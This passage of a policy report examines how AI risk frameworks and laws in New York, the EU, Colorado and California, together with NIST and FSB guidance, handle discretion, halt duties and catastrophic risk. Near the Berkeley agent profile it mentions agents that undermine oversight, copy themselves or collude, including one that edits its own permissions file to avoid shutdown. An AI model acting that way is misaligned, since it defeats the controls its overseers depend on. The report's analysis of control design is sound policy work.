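| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

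The 95 percent of employers without a posted audit may not all have broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others violate the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city.

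Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell University graduates, so retailers and warehouses may behave differently. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The more basic problem is that even a perfect search of public websites can't show what an employer has decided in private.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the warning level of 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers may also be withholding bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study estimated that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer may find it safer to risk a city fine of up to $1,500 a day than to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

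The state comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes them. The city's consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

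An employer's decision that the law didn't apply was formally open to review but almost unconstrained in practice, because the applicants who were supposed to complain couldn't know they had grounds to. Anyone who rates a text's discretion as "reviewed" should check that the reviewer has the information and staff to review decisions. The different results for the 32 companies also suggest that how strict an evidence requirement is depends on who reads the evidence.

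According to DLA Piper, the agency has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and plans to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help with the weights, which do not appear in any public document. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Europe: when experts cannot classify a system

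A company that tries to follow the law faithfully can also be unsure how it applies. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 business systems under the drafts of the EU AI Act.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

If all the unclear systems turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would rise from 18 to 58 percent. The European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk.

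Much of the uncertainty came from single terms, such as "safety component". Software that predicts when an elevator needs maintenance may not be part of the elevator, and it is arguable whether AI with a safety-critical job is a safety component if a mechanical brake would prevent an accident anyway. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten systems were unclear, partly because the drafts did not settle when a company that looks for fraud or money laundering is acting on behalf of the police.

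The drafts were only partly responsible for the unclear results. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which makes the 2023 data available, notes that missing details about some systems also contributed. A company classifying its own product would know more about it, but would also have a financial reason to prefer one of the answers.

The law has changed since then. The final Act of 2024 contains a filter, Article 6(3), under which a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify 628 German AI startups under the final text and could not classify 69 of them, or 11 percent. It classed a quarter of the other 559 as high-risk.

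The fall from 40 to 11 percent doesn't show that the final text is that much clearer, because the newer study counts startups by their riskiest use, covers different products, and relies on a language model with human checks. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports on 78 employees of a large international company who were observed or surveyed as they classified AI systems with an online tool. They worked with the final Act and still had trouble with its definitions and scope. Clear explanations and practical examples helped them considerably, which suggests that profile writers can reduce unwanted discretion over application by including a few worked cases.

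The Commission is now supplying such cases in draft guidelines from May 2026, which describe which uses are high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains how the guidelines limit providers' room for interpretation. A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by calling a component a "performance optimiser" if its failure could realistically injure someone. A blanket ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough either if the marketing material points customers toward those uses.

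A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) filter must also document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but lawmakers kept it. This is an improvement on New York, where an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply without leaving any record. But a provider that believes its system was never on the high-risk list would not register it.

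### Colorado drops its link to NIST

Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could demonstrate this with a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF. The law let companies decide how to build the program, including where to set most of the thresholds, which the AI RMF leaves to its users.

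On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that it no longer requires risk management programs or annual impact assessments. None of the new duties for developers and deployers refers to NIST. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. A company that built its program around the AI RMF to comply with Colorado law can keep the program, but no longer has that legal reason to do so.

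The new law is more specific about several duties. After a refusal or another adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the technology played. It must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The person who reviews a contested decision must be trained, must have the authority to override it, and must not simply default to the system's output.

Two phrases in the law still leave a lot of room for interpretation. The company owes a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers technology only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The employer that gives an AI score 30 percent of the weight would probably fall under this law, although it could place itself outside New York's law.

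Some of this discretion will move to the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumers' rights by January 1, 2027, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* predicts that the rules will also give guidance on "materially influence." The rules will give companies clearer answers, but the deadline for adopting them is the same day the companies' duties begin.

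### Europe's harmonized standards

The EU has a more developed way of linking law to technical documents. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Commission asks European standards bodies, which are private associations, to work out the details. If it accepts the result and publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, the document becomes a harmonized standard. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements it covers.

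Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that meets the law in another way has to show that its own solution is good enough. A competitor that used the standard starts with a presumption that it complies. Most companies will probably follow the standard, so the committee that decides what "appropriate accuracy" means for a hiring tool, or which method a provider must use to determine it, will be deciding for much of the market.

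The standards bodies are what Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal call intermediaries, with the strengths and weaknesses they describe. Engineers on a committee know more about testing than most members of parliament. But companies can afford to send people to years of meetings, while few patients' groups or trade unions can. The Commission checks the resulting standard before giving it legal effect, but depends on the same experts for much of the detail.

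The law also depends on the standards being finished on time. The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. In its 2025 proposal to change the schedule, the European Commission cited the lack of harmonized standards and delays in naming national authorities. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the Commission wanted the duties to start only after standards or similar specifications were available, but no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses.

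In the recitals to the amendment, the Council of the EU also refers to the "delayed preparation of standards". But the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026, no longer ties the start of the duties to the standards, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. According to Paul, Weiss, the new fixed dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

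Under the Commission's proposal, a slow committee could have postponed legal duties by more than a year without anyone voting for a delay. With fixed dates, a slow committee would instead leave companies to interpret "appropriate" for themselves. The discretion that lawmakers meant to give the standards bodies would return to the providers, at least until the first enforcement cases.

### Bank examiners and voluntary guidance

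A voluntary text can gain force even if no law refers to it. ZwillGen expects the finance sector's AI framework to come up in bank examinations "even where no regulator expressly incorporates" it. An examiner who needs questions about AI may use a list the industry has already accepted. A bank that skipped a control objective would then have to explain why, and ZwillGen advises firms to document their reasons for any deviation.

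This is only a law firm's forecast. If an examiner treated the framework as binding, a bank could reply that neither the framework nor the Federal Reserve's revised guidance on models is binding.

If the forecast is correct, discretion would move to the individual examiner. That may be harder for a bank than a written rule, because one examiner may accept the bank's choice of adoption stage and the next may not. FTI Consulting calls the questionnaire behind that choice a subjective assessment and notes that opinions can differ within an organization. A bank's own file would at least show which facts the bank relied on.

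### Does legal force reduce discretion or move it?

The cases suggest that law reduces discretion over some choices, because a company can ignore a voluntary profile but not a statute. For other choices, they suggest that law mostly moves discretion to whoever writes the standard.

| Case | What the law settles | Who makes the remaining choices |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Which ratios to calculate, how often, and that employers must publish them | Employers decide on application and on what to do about a bad ratio |
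| Texas | Very little about the framework itself | The company first, then the attorney general and courts; NIST through new versions |
| Colorado's new law | Deadlines, records and who may review a decision | The attorney general through rules, and companies on what is "commercially reasonable" |
| EU high-risk duties | Which subjects a provider must deal with | Standards bodies if they finish, providers if they don't |

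New York's legislators settled some questions in the law itself, so employers have no choice on those points. The EU and Texas each referred to a text written by others, which gives its writers influence over what counts as compliance. Where a law sets no rule, the company decides, as it does on thresholds in New York. California's law on the most capable AI models goes further and leaves large developers to write much of the framework they must follow.

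So the claim that law moves discretion is right about laws that refer to frameworks, which is how profiles usually enter the law. The move can still be useful. Everybody can read a threshold set by a committee and object to it, whereas if 10,000 employers each chose their own, most of the choices would be private and nobody could compare them. But the committee can also be wrong for all 10,000 at once, and correcting a standard may take years.

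Giving a profile legal force can even create new discretion. Before Texas passed its act, nobody had to decide what "substantial" compliance with the GenAI Profile meant, because the profile was a set of 212 suggestions. Writers who think a legislature might one day refer to their profile can give courts something more definite to apply by marking a minimum set of actions, setting a method for choosing thresholds and dating every version.

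## What happens to catastrophic risk in sector profiles

One of the strictest sentences in the AI RMF has no number and appears in Part 1, in a passage on which risks to deal with first. When an AI system presents unacceptable negative risk, both its development and its deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk well enough. (NIST writes "negative" because its definition of risk includes benefits.) The sentence gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

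NIST otherwise lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, so these examples are an unusual limit. On a plain reading, a company can't choose to tolerate a catastrophic risk, because NIST has already classed it as unacceptable. The company also shouldn't wait for an accident before halting, since a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. But the halt provision is voluntary, like the rest of the framework. It doesn't specify who must order the halt, and NIST doesn't define "catastrophic."

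### From halting a system to remediating its risks

Compliance staff usually work from numbered outcomes, which makes an unnumbered sentence easy to lose. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) maps the AI RMF to the Secure Controls Framework catalog, and its rows start at GOVERN 1.0, the heading of the Core's first category. A company that copies the mapping into a spreadsheet gets rows for its AI inventory and staff roles, but none for the halt provision, which comes before the Core.

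Two numbered outcomes in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework come close to a rule for stopping a dangerous system. MANAGE 1.1 has the organization decide whether development or deployment should proceed, but it doesn't specify any finding that would rule this out. MANAGE 2.4 covers switching off systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". If a chatbot for biology questions gave someone accurate help with a dangerous pathogen, its owner could argue that it was working as intended. NIST's explanation of MANAGE 2.4, which myctrl.tools reproduces, adds other reasons for deactivating a system, such as risks above tolerance thresholds or remedies beyond the organization's capacity. These additions help, but the organization still sets the thresholds.

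Two actions in the GenAI Profile, GV-1.3-006 and GV-1.3-007, do more to preserve the halt provision. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026), the catalog's mapping of that profile, pairs each action with one control, at strength 5. The table traces the provision as far as AAT-18.1, the control paired with GV-1.3-007.

| Question | AI RMF, Part 1 | GV-1.3-006 | GV-1.3-007 | AAT-18.1 |
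|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| On what? | Development and deployment of an AI system | The organization's risk tolerances | Development or deployment of a generative AI system | Risks related to AI |
| What trigger? | Unacceptable risk, for example when catastrophic risks are present | Unacceptable risk, for example when large-scale risks could occur | Unacceptable risk, with no examples | Assessments and other analysis |
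| How strictly? | Should cease until the risk is manageable | Suggested: reevaluate the tolerances | Suggested: devise a plan to halt | Prioritize, respond and remediate |
| What evidence? | None specified | None specified | A plan | None specified |

The profile's restriction to generative AI counts as tailoring because the title declares it. The change from "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur" is undeclared, since NIST does not explain it, but it widens the trigger for action. For example, a failure that closed every bank in one state for a day would be large-scale but hardly catastrophic. An organization that follows the new wording would act on such a risk sooner.

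The most serious loss of meaning is in how an organization should respond to the risk. Under the AI RMF, it should stop development and deployment. Under GV-1.3-006, it should reconsider its risk tolerances, and nothing in the wording prevents it from raising them. GV-1.3-007 restores the halt only as a plan, which a company could write and never use. It also changes "development and deployment" to "development or deployment", so a company could plan to withdraw a product while it keeps training the model.

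The GenAI Profile leaves the AI RMF in force. Someone who reads both documents learns that work should stop and that the organization needs a plan for stopping, which is better than either text alone. Someone who works only from the profile's list of actions gets the plan without the duty to carry it out. The profile's actions under MANAGE 2.4 are closer to daily practice. In myctrl.tools' *MG-2.4-002*, for instance, staff don't need to halt anything themselves, but they escalate incidents that meet specific criteria for deactivation to the organization's risk management authority, which has to decide.

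AAT-18.1 omits the halt altogether. Suppose a company's own tests show that its model gives useful help with nerve agents. The company adds a filter, marks the risk as remediated and continues to sell the model. It has prioritized, responded and remediated, so it meets the control even if users can bypass the filter within a day. The mapping records only that the two texts intersect, so the row isn't wrong, but it doesn't show that the company has a plan to halt.

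In GV-1.3-006, NIST suggests that organizations ask whether their risk tolerance is right. Under the corresponding control, AAT-10.4, organizations instead show that the remaining risk does not exceed their tolerance. This nearly reverses NIST's suggestion, because a company that tolerates too much risk passes more easily.

The Secure Controls Framework has a better match for GV-1.3-007. Under AAT-15.2, *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies*, an organization defines the criteria for deactivating AI and the people responsible. This would settle who acts, which NIST leaves open. But the mapping uses AAT-15.2 for GV-4.1-002, an action on measuring risk, and the control's trigger is again performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use. A company that wants to keep NIST's meaning has to write its own control, specifying which finding obliges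 it to stop, who gives the order and who may allow a restart.

### What two sector documents contain

The finance framework adopts NIST's numbered outcomes, so the halt provision missing from them is also missing from the framework. It includes MANAGE 2.4, so a bank will probably find some control objectives on switching systems off. It is less clear whether the framework draws on the GenAI Profile, which contains the halt plan and the tests for weapons misuse. KPMG's list of the framework's references includes "NIST AI 600-1 (AI RMF 1.0)", which combines the GenAI Profile's number with the name of its parent document, the AI RMF.

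Taft summarizes ten of the 230 objectives. They concern legal compliance, suppliers, acceptable use, privacy and stakeholders' views. None of them imposes a duty to stop or concerns mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. Taft chose objectives that lawyers can help with, so the ten are weak evidence about the other 220. A bank can check those for duties to stop by searching the matrix for "halt", "cease", "suspend" and "deactivate", then reading what triggers each duty.

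The U.S. Department of the Treasury presented the framework as a way to support "quicker and more widespread adoption" of AI, along with consumer protection and resilience. KPMG says the framework is not an exhaustive catalog of AI risks.

NIST's concept note for critical infrastructure is only two pages long. The table compares it with what is known of the finance framework.

| Concern | Finance framework | Critical-infrastructure concept note |
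|---|---|---|
| Duty to stop | Inherits MANAGE 2.4; no such duty among the ten objectives that Taft summarizes | Fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, but no duty to stop development or deployment |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Not among the ten | Absent; the note covers attacks on AI systems, which is a different subject |
| Loss of human control | Not among the ten | Absent as a risk; examples include human-in-the-loop oversight and alerts to supervisors |

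The halt provision concerns whether the utility should be running the system at all. Fail-safe operation is easy to confuse with it, but covers only what happens when something breaks. A power company with excellent fail-safe controllers could keep using an AI system that had twice come close to blacking out a region, because the controllers worked each time.

Human oversight has a similar limit. One example in the note is an optimization system that degrades gracefully while alerting supervisors. This assumes that the alert arrives in time and that the supervisor can take over. Loss of control begins when either assumption fails, for example when an agent acts faster than anyone can follow.

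These gaps are still easy to fix because NIST is collecting input for the profile. A utility could propose a sentence on when to withdraw a system. NIST may not see this as an obvious addition, since the note ends with the aim of giving infrastructure sectors "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools".

### When many banks rely on the same model

Finance has its own large-scale risk, even without weapons or rogue AI. Many firms could fail together because they use the same models. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report, describes how this could happen. A few companies provide most of the cloud services, hardware and foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build products on), and some of them own several parts of the supply chain. Firms that rely on the same models, data or infrastructure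 may then behave alike, which the FSB warns could worsen market stress, cash shortages and falls in asset prices.

Suppose ten banks use the same AI model to decide when to sell bonds, and the model treats a fall in prices as a signal to sell. When prices dip, all ten banks sell, which pushes prices down further and strengthens the signal. If the banks used different models, some would probably hold their bonds or buy more.

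One bank's risk register can't show this danger. In the next table, each bank's model has a 2 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. The first column assumes the failures are independent, and the second assumes the banks share one model that fails at all of them or none.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank's model fails | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of banks hit per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
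| Chance that five or more banks are hit in the same year | About 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 50 |

Real cases fall between the columns, because banks with different models still train them on similar data, and one model can behave differently in two banks. But the first row shows what each bank's risk manager sees, and it is the same in both columns, so an auditor could visit all ten banks, find all their records in order and still miss the difference.

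A profile for individual firms can even add to the problem. If every bank chooses its supplier by the same criteria, many will choose the same one, and concentration will increase even though each bank's decision is sensible.

Several of the FSB's 12 practices for financial institutions are relevant to this risk. Under the first, a bank's board considers AI when it sets the bank's risk appetite and tolerance, and could prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. Under the twelfth, the bank manages the risks of using outside suppliers, including concentration. A board can reduce its own bank's dependence on one supplier, but it can't see how many other banks rely on that supplier.

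The Cyber Risk Institute, which publishes the finance framework, agrees. In its response to the consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it writes that individual institutions' practices alone "may not fully address" such risks. It wants regulators to treat concentration as a shared concern that needs coordinated oversight of the whole system. The institute speaks for financial firms, which may prefer that regulators do this work, but the arithmetic supports its position.

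Concern about the most capable models also ended up in a separate document. Orrick (2026), a law firm, points out that the FSB's practices were not designed to address risks from frontier models, although some of them would help. The FSB's chair, Bailey (2026), warned about those risks in August in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Ministers and central bankers can act on such a letter, but it gives a bank's compliance officer nothing to put in a control. The FSB's final report, published in October, also has 12 practices, according to Lai (2026) in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

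A firm-level profile can still help by producing the information that a supervisor needs. An invented clause could read: "Once a year, the chief risk officer must report to the supervisor the name and version of every foundation model behind a critical function, and how many days the bank could run that function without it." The supervisor could then count how many banks depend on each model. The Cyber Risk Institute proposes an AI bill of materials that lists the models, data sources and other components behind each use, which would make the report easier to write.

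The supervisor should also ask each bank which fallback it plans to use. If eight banks plan to switch to the same second supplier, that supplier may not be able to serve them all at once.

### Why these concerns drop out

Profile writers seldom explain why catastrophic risk is missing from their text, so readers have to infer the reasons from what they did write. Five reasons seem likely, and some are much better than others.

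Organizations set their own risk tolerance, but other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of capital, and its trading system has a 1 percent chance each year of setting off a crisis that costs the economy $20 billion in all. The bank can't lose more than its capital, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, while the expected loss to the economy is $200 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $50 million a year would save the economy far more than it costs, but the bank would be spending $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. This is probably the main reason profiles leave out catastrophic risk, because risk tolerance appears at almost every step, including in AAT-10.4, the FSB's first practice and the criteria for deactivation that myctrl.tools lists under MANAGE 2. It doesn't justify the omission, because a profile writer can set a limit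 that users may not raise, as NIST did in the halt provision.

Another reason is that the reader of a sector profile usually buys AI rather than building it. A plan to test a model for weapons misuse before development begins, as in GV-1.3-003, is of no use to a hospital that rents the finished product. This is a good reason to drop the half of the halt provision that concerns development, but not the half that concerns deployment, which is what the hospital does. Buyers such as banks and hospitals also decide how much an agent is allowed to do, and they create risks of their own when they give it access to payments, records or machines. The FSB notes that overriding or repairing an agent's unauthorized actions can be "difficult or impossible for humans", and that several agents may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

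Some harms cross sectors, so each profile writer can reasonably leave them to someone else. An outage at one model supplier could stop loan decisions, hospital alarms and water monitoring at once, but the finance profile covers only the loans. The critical-infrastructure profile could address such harms, since NIST intends it for all infrastructure sectors and has promised to promote visibility across the AI supply chain.

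Catastrophes are also rare, and nobody has a reliable probability for one without precedent. The GenAI Profile leaves out speculative risks of future systems partly for this reason. This is fair for scenarios that depend on abilities no model has shown, but not for every catastrophic risk. Shared suppliers have already failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in banks, hospitals and airlines. Bank supervisors also don't need to agree on a recession's probability to run a stress test. They invent a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would survive it. The FSB already recommends including AI scenarios in cybersecurity tests, and a supervisor could add one in which the most widely used model is unavailable for a week.

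Auditors prefer what an organization can document. Lowenstein Sandler describes the finance framework's reference guide as more than 400 pages of evidence examples that support audit and supervisory review. An objective with no obvious evidence would look odd there, and a bank can't document a catastrophe that didn't occur. But this is the weakest of the five reasons, because a bank can easily document a halt plan. It can show who has the authority to stop a system, when the last drill took place and how many minutes it took, which makes the plan a better audit item than many of the policies that auditors already accept.

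### Should developers carry these duties instead?

A hospital may be right to leave weapons misuse out of its AI policy. It has no weapons experts, it can't inspect the inside of a model it rents, and it shouldn't be collecting dangerous test questions. If thousands of hospitals tested the same model, most would do it badly, and only the developer could fix what they found. Refusing to use the model would also achieve little. A hospital that switched off its sepsis alarm because the underlying model could help a terrorist would lose the alarm without preventing the terrorist from using the model.

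This argument for giving the duties to developers is convincing for mass-casualty misuse. It is weaker for loss of control, since a bank that lets an agent move money without approval has created much of the risk itself. It doesn't work for correlated failure, because a developer knows its direct customers but often doesn't know which banks depend on the model for critical work through another company's product, or what those banks would do without it.

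Even for misuse, the argument succeeds only if the duties exist upstream and the deployer finds out whether the developer has met them.

Laws such as California's put some duties on the largest developers. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further by requiring covered developers to retain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down powerful systems, according to *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, a page from the security vendor Indusface. Neither the laws nor the bill helps much when a hospital downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, because only the hospital can turn that copy off. A profile that leaves halting to developers should therefore make an exception for models that the organization runs itself.

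Information about a model often has to pass through a company between the developer and the user. For example, the developer knows how the model performed in tests, but the hospital buys a product that a software company built on it. The FSB warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. The hospital could therefore be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

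The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes a catalog of AI controls, has a workable pattern for this. Its *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* gives customers separate guidance for checking whether their providers' attestations meet their own control objectives, so they don't repeat the providers' work. But when a provider says "our model passed safety testing", the tests could have been about nerve agents or leaked passwords, so the customer has to ask which.

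When a developer halts a model, its customers lose service. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if a bank's managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop. A developer likewise has a strong reason to delay a halt if it knows that 300 hospitals would lose their alarms. A deployer's fallback plan therefore makes it easier for the developer to halt the model.

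A profile for hospitals could hand the duty over openly. An invented clause might read:

"We leave testing models for weapons misuse to the developer, because we cannot do it ourselves. Before the hospital buys a tool that runs on a general-purpose model, the purchasing officer must obtain a dated statement from the developer listing the weapons tests it ran on that version and the results that would make it withdraw the model. The contract must require the supplier to tell the hospital within 24 hours if the developer changes, restricts or withdraws the model. Once a year, every ward that uses the tool must work one shift without it."

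The first sentence makes the omission tailoring, because it declares what the hospital leaves out and why.

The purchasing officer can check that the statement has a date and names the right version, but not whether the tests were any good. Judging the tests takes an outside evaluator whom the hospital trusts. The supplier may also refuse to sign for a small hospital. The hospital association that writes the profile has more bargaining power, and could negotiate the clause once for all its members.

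## Profiles written for developers of the most capable models

A hospital that leaves weapons testing to the developer assumes that somebody has given the developer that duty. Two profiles from the University of California, Berkeley, a code of practice under the EU AI Act, and laws in California and New York address developers directly and explicitly name catastrophic risk. They describe the danger in much more detail than the AI RMF does, but they mostly let the developer decide how much danger is too much.

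### Berkeley's extension of the AI RMF

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), now at version 1.1 or later, for companies that build models with many possible uses. The profile adapts the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, ISO's standard on AI risk, to the problems of these developers. It keeps NIST's numbering and puts some subcategories first, including these:

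- MAP 1.5: set risk tolerances that rule out unacceptable risks
- MAP 5.1: find out whether the model could have severe or catastrophic impacts
- MEASURE 1.1: have red teams, meaning testers who act as attackers, look for dangerous capabilities
- MANAGE 1.1: use the results when deciding whether to go ahead
- GOVERN 2.1: take on the tasks for which the developer has better information or skills than its customers

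The profile restores some of the meaning lost in NIST's own documents. The halt provision has no number in the AI RMF, so a developer working through the numbered items could miss the duty to stop. The Berkeley researchers connect the provision with MAP 1.5, so the developer will come across it there.

Berkeley's profile also extends GOVERN 2.1 from roles inside one organization, as in NIST's version, to roles across the whole supply chain. It assigns the work to whoever can do it best, which for weapons testing is the developer.

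The developer still sets the thresholds, and the profile is voluntary. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, an article by the profile's writers in Tech Policy Press, calls for criteria for unacceptable risk, mandatory standards, and regulators with enough authority and money to enforce them. The writers also tried out the profile's guidance retrospectively in a companion document. Other profile writers could do the same, because it exposes clauses that nobody can apply.

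In February 2026, the center published a second profile, for AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Nada Madkour and five colleagues wrote the profile, and they consider traditional, model-centered approaches inadequate for systems that act on their own.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that the profile identifies real risks, such as agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude. It objects that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". For example, a company might use a control that shuts down any agent that exceeds its permissions. An agent that can edit the file listing those permissions could add the ones it needs and avoid being shut down.

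The objection is strong against controls the agent can reach, but weaker against controls on separate systems. A company can turn the objection into a testable clause that bars the agent from having write access to its own permissions and requires a tester to try, twice a year, to get the agent to change them anyway.

### The EU code, step by step

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, the Act instead uses a threshold for training compute, classifying models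 trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as presenting systemic risk, and the European Commission can add others.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned these duties into a procedure. The Commission had appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety and security chapter. The code is a voluntary way to comply, as the chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces it. Following it does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonized standard does.

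A developer that signs goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that describes how it will manage systemic risk, and reviews it at least every 12 months.
2. It identifies the systemic risks that its model could create, and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
3. It analyzes each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
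4. It compares the results with its acceptance criteria and decides whether to proceed.
5. If the risk isn't acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the analysis, or holds the model back.
6. It sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The list in step 2 always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Commenters had asked NIST to include headings on loss of control and manipulation in the GenAI Profile, but NIST didn't. A developer that has signed the code must cover both subjects.

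Developers exercise their discretion in step 4. Under Commitment 4, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and then to deciding whether to proceed with development, sale or use. Samwald and colleagues want measurable tiers, usually based on what the model can do, with a safety margin and at least one tier that the model has not reached, but they don't specify where any tier begins.

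Suppose two developers give their models the same 100 hacking tasks, and each model solves 60. One developer's top risk tier starts at 50 solved tasks and the other's at 80. Although both have followed the procedure and their models are equally dangerous, the first has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its model without them.

Even so, the code preserves more of the halt provision than the GenAI Profile does, because the developer has to make and justify a decision about each model. The AI Office receives the reports, so it could compare the two developers and ask why one tolerates so much more risk than the other.

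OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How strict step 4 is in practice depends on whether the Commission is willing to reject a developer's criteria as too lenient.

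### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California and New York put a number on catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* sets out, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

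- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude more than the numbers suggest. The table applies them to five invented events.

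| Event | Does a foreseeable risk of it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps an amateur make a nerve agent that could kill 60 people | Yes | Weapons help, more than 50 people |
| An agent breaks into a payment network on its own and steals $1.5 billion | Yes | Theft without human oversight, more than $1 billion |
| A gang picks the targets, directs the attack and uses a model to write the malware, causing $3 billion in damage | Probably not | Humans oversee the attack, and the clause on expert help covers only weapons |
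| Agents commit 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each | Probably not | The total is $2 billion, but not from a single incident |
| Ten banks' shared model sells bonds at the same moment, and investors lose $5 billion | No | No weapon, crime or loss of control |

The last row describes the correlated failure that the finance sector worries about, so a bank can't assume that a developer's work on "catastrophic risk" covers it. The definition also sets the size of the harm but not its probability, so the developer first has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss is "material".

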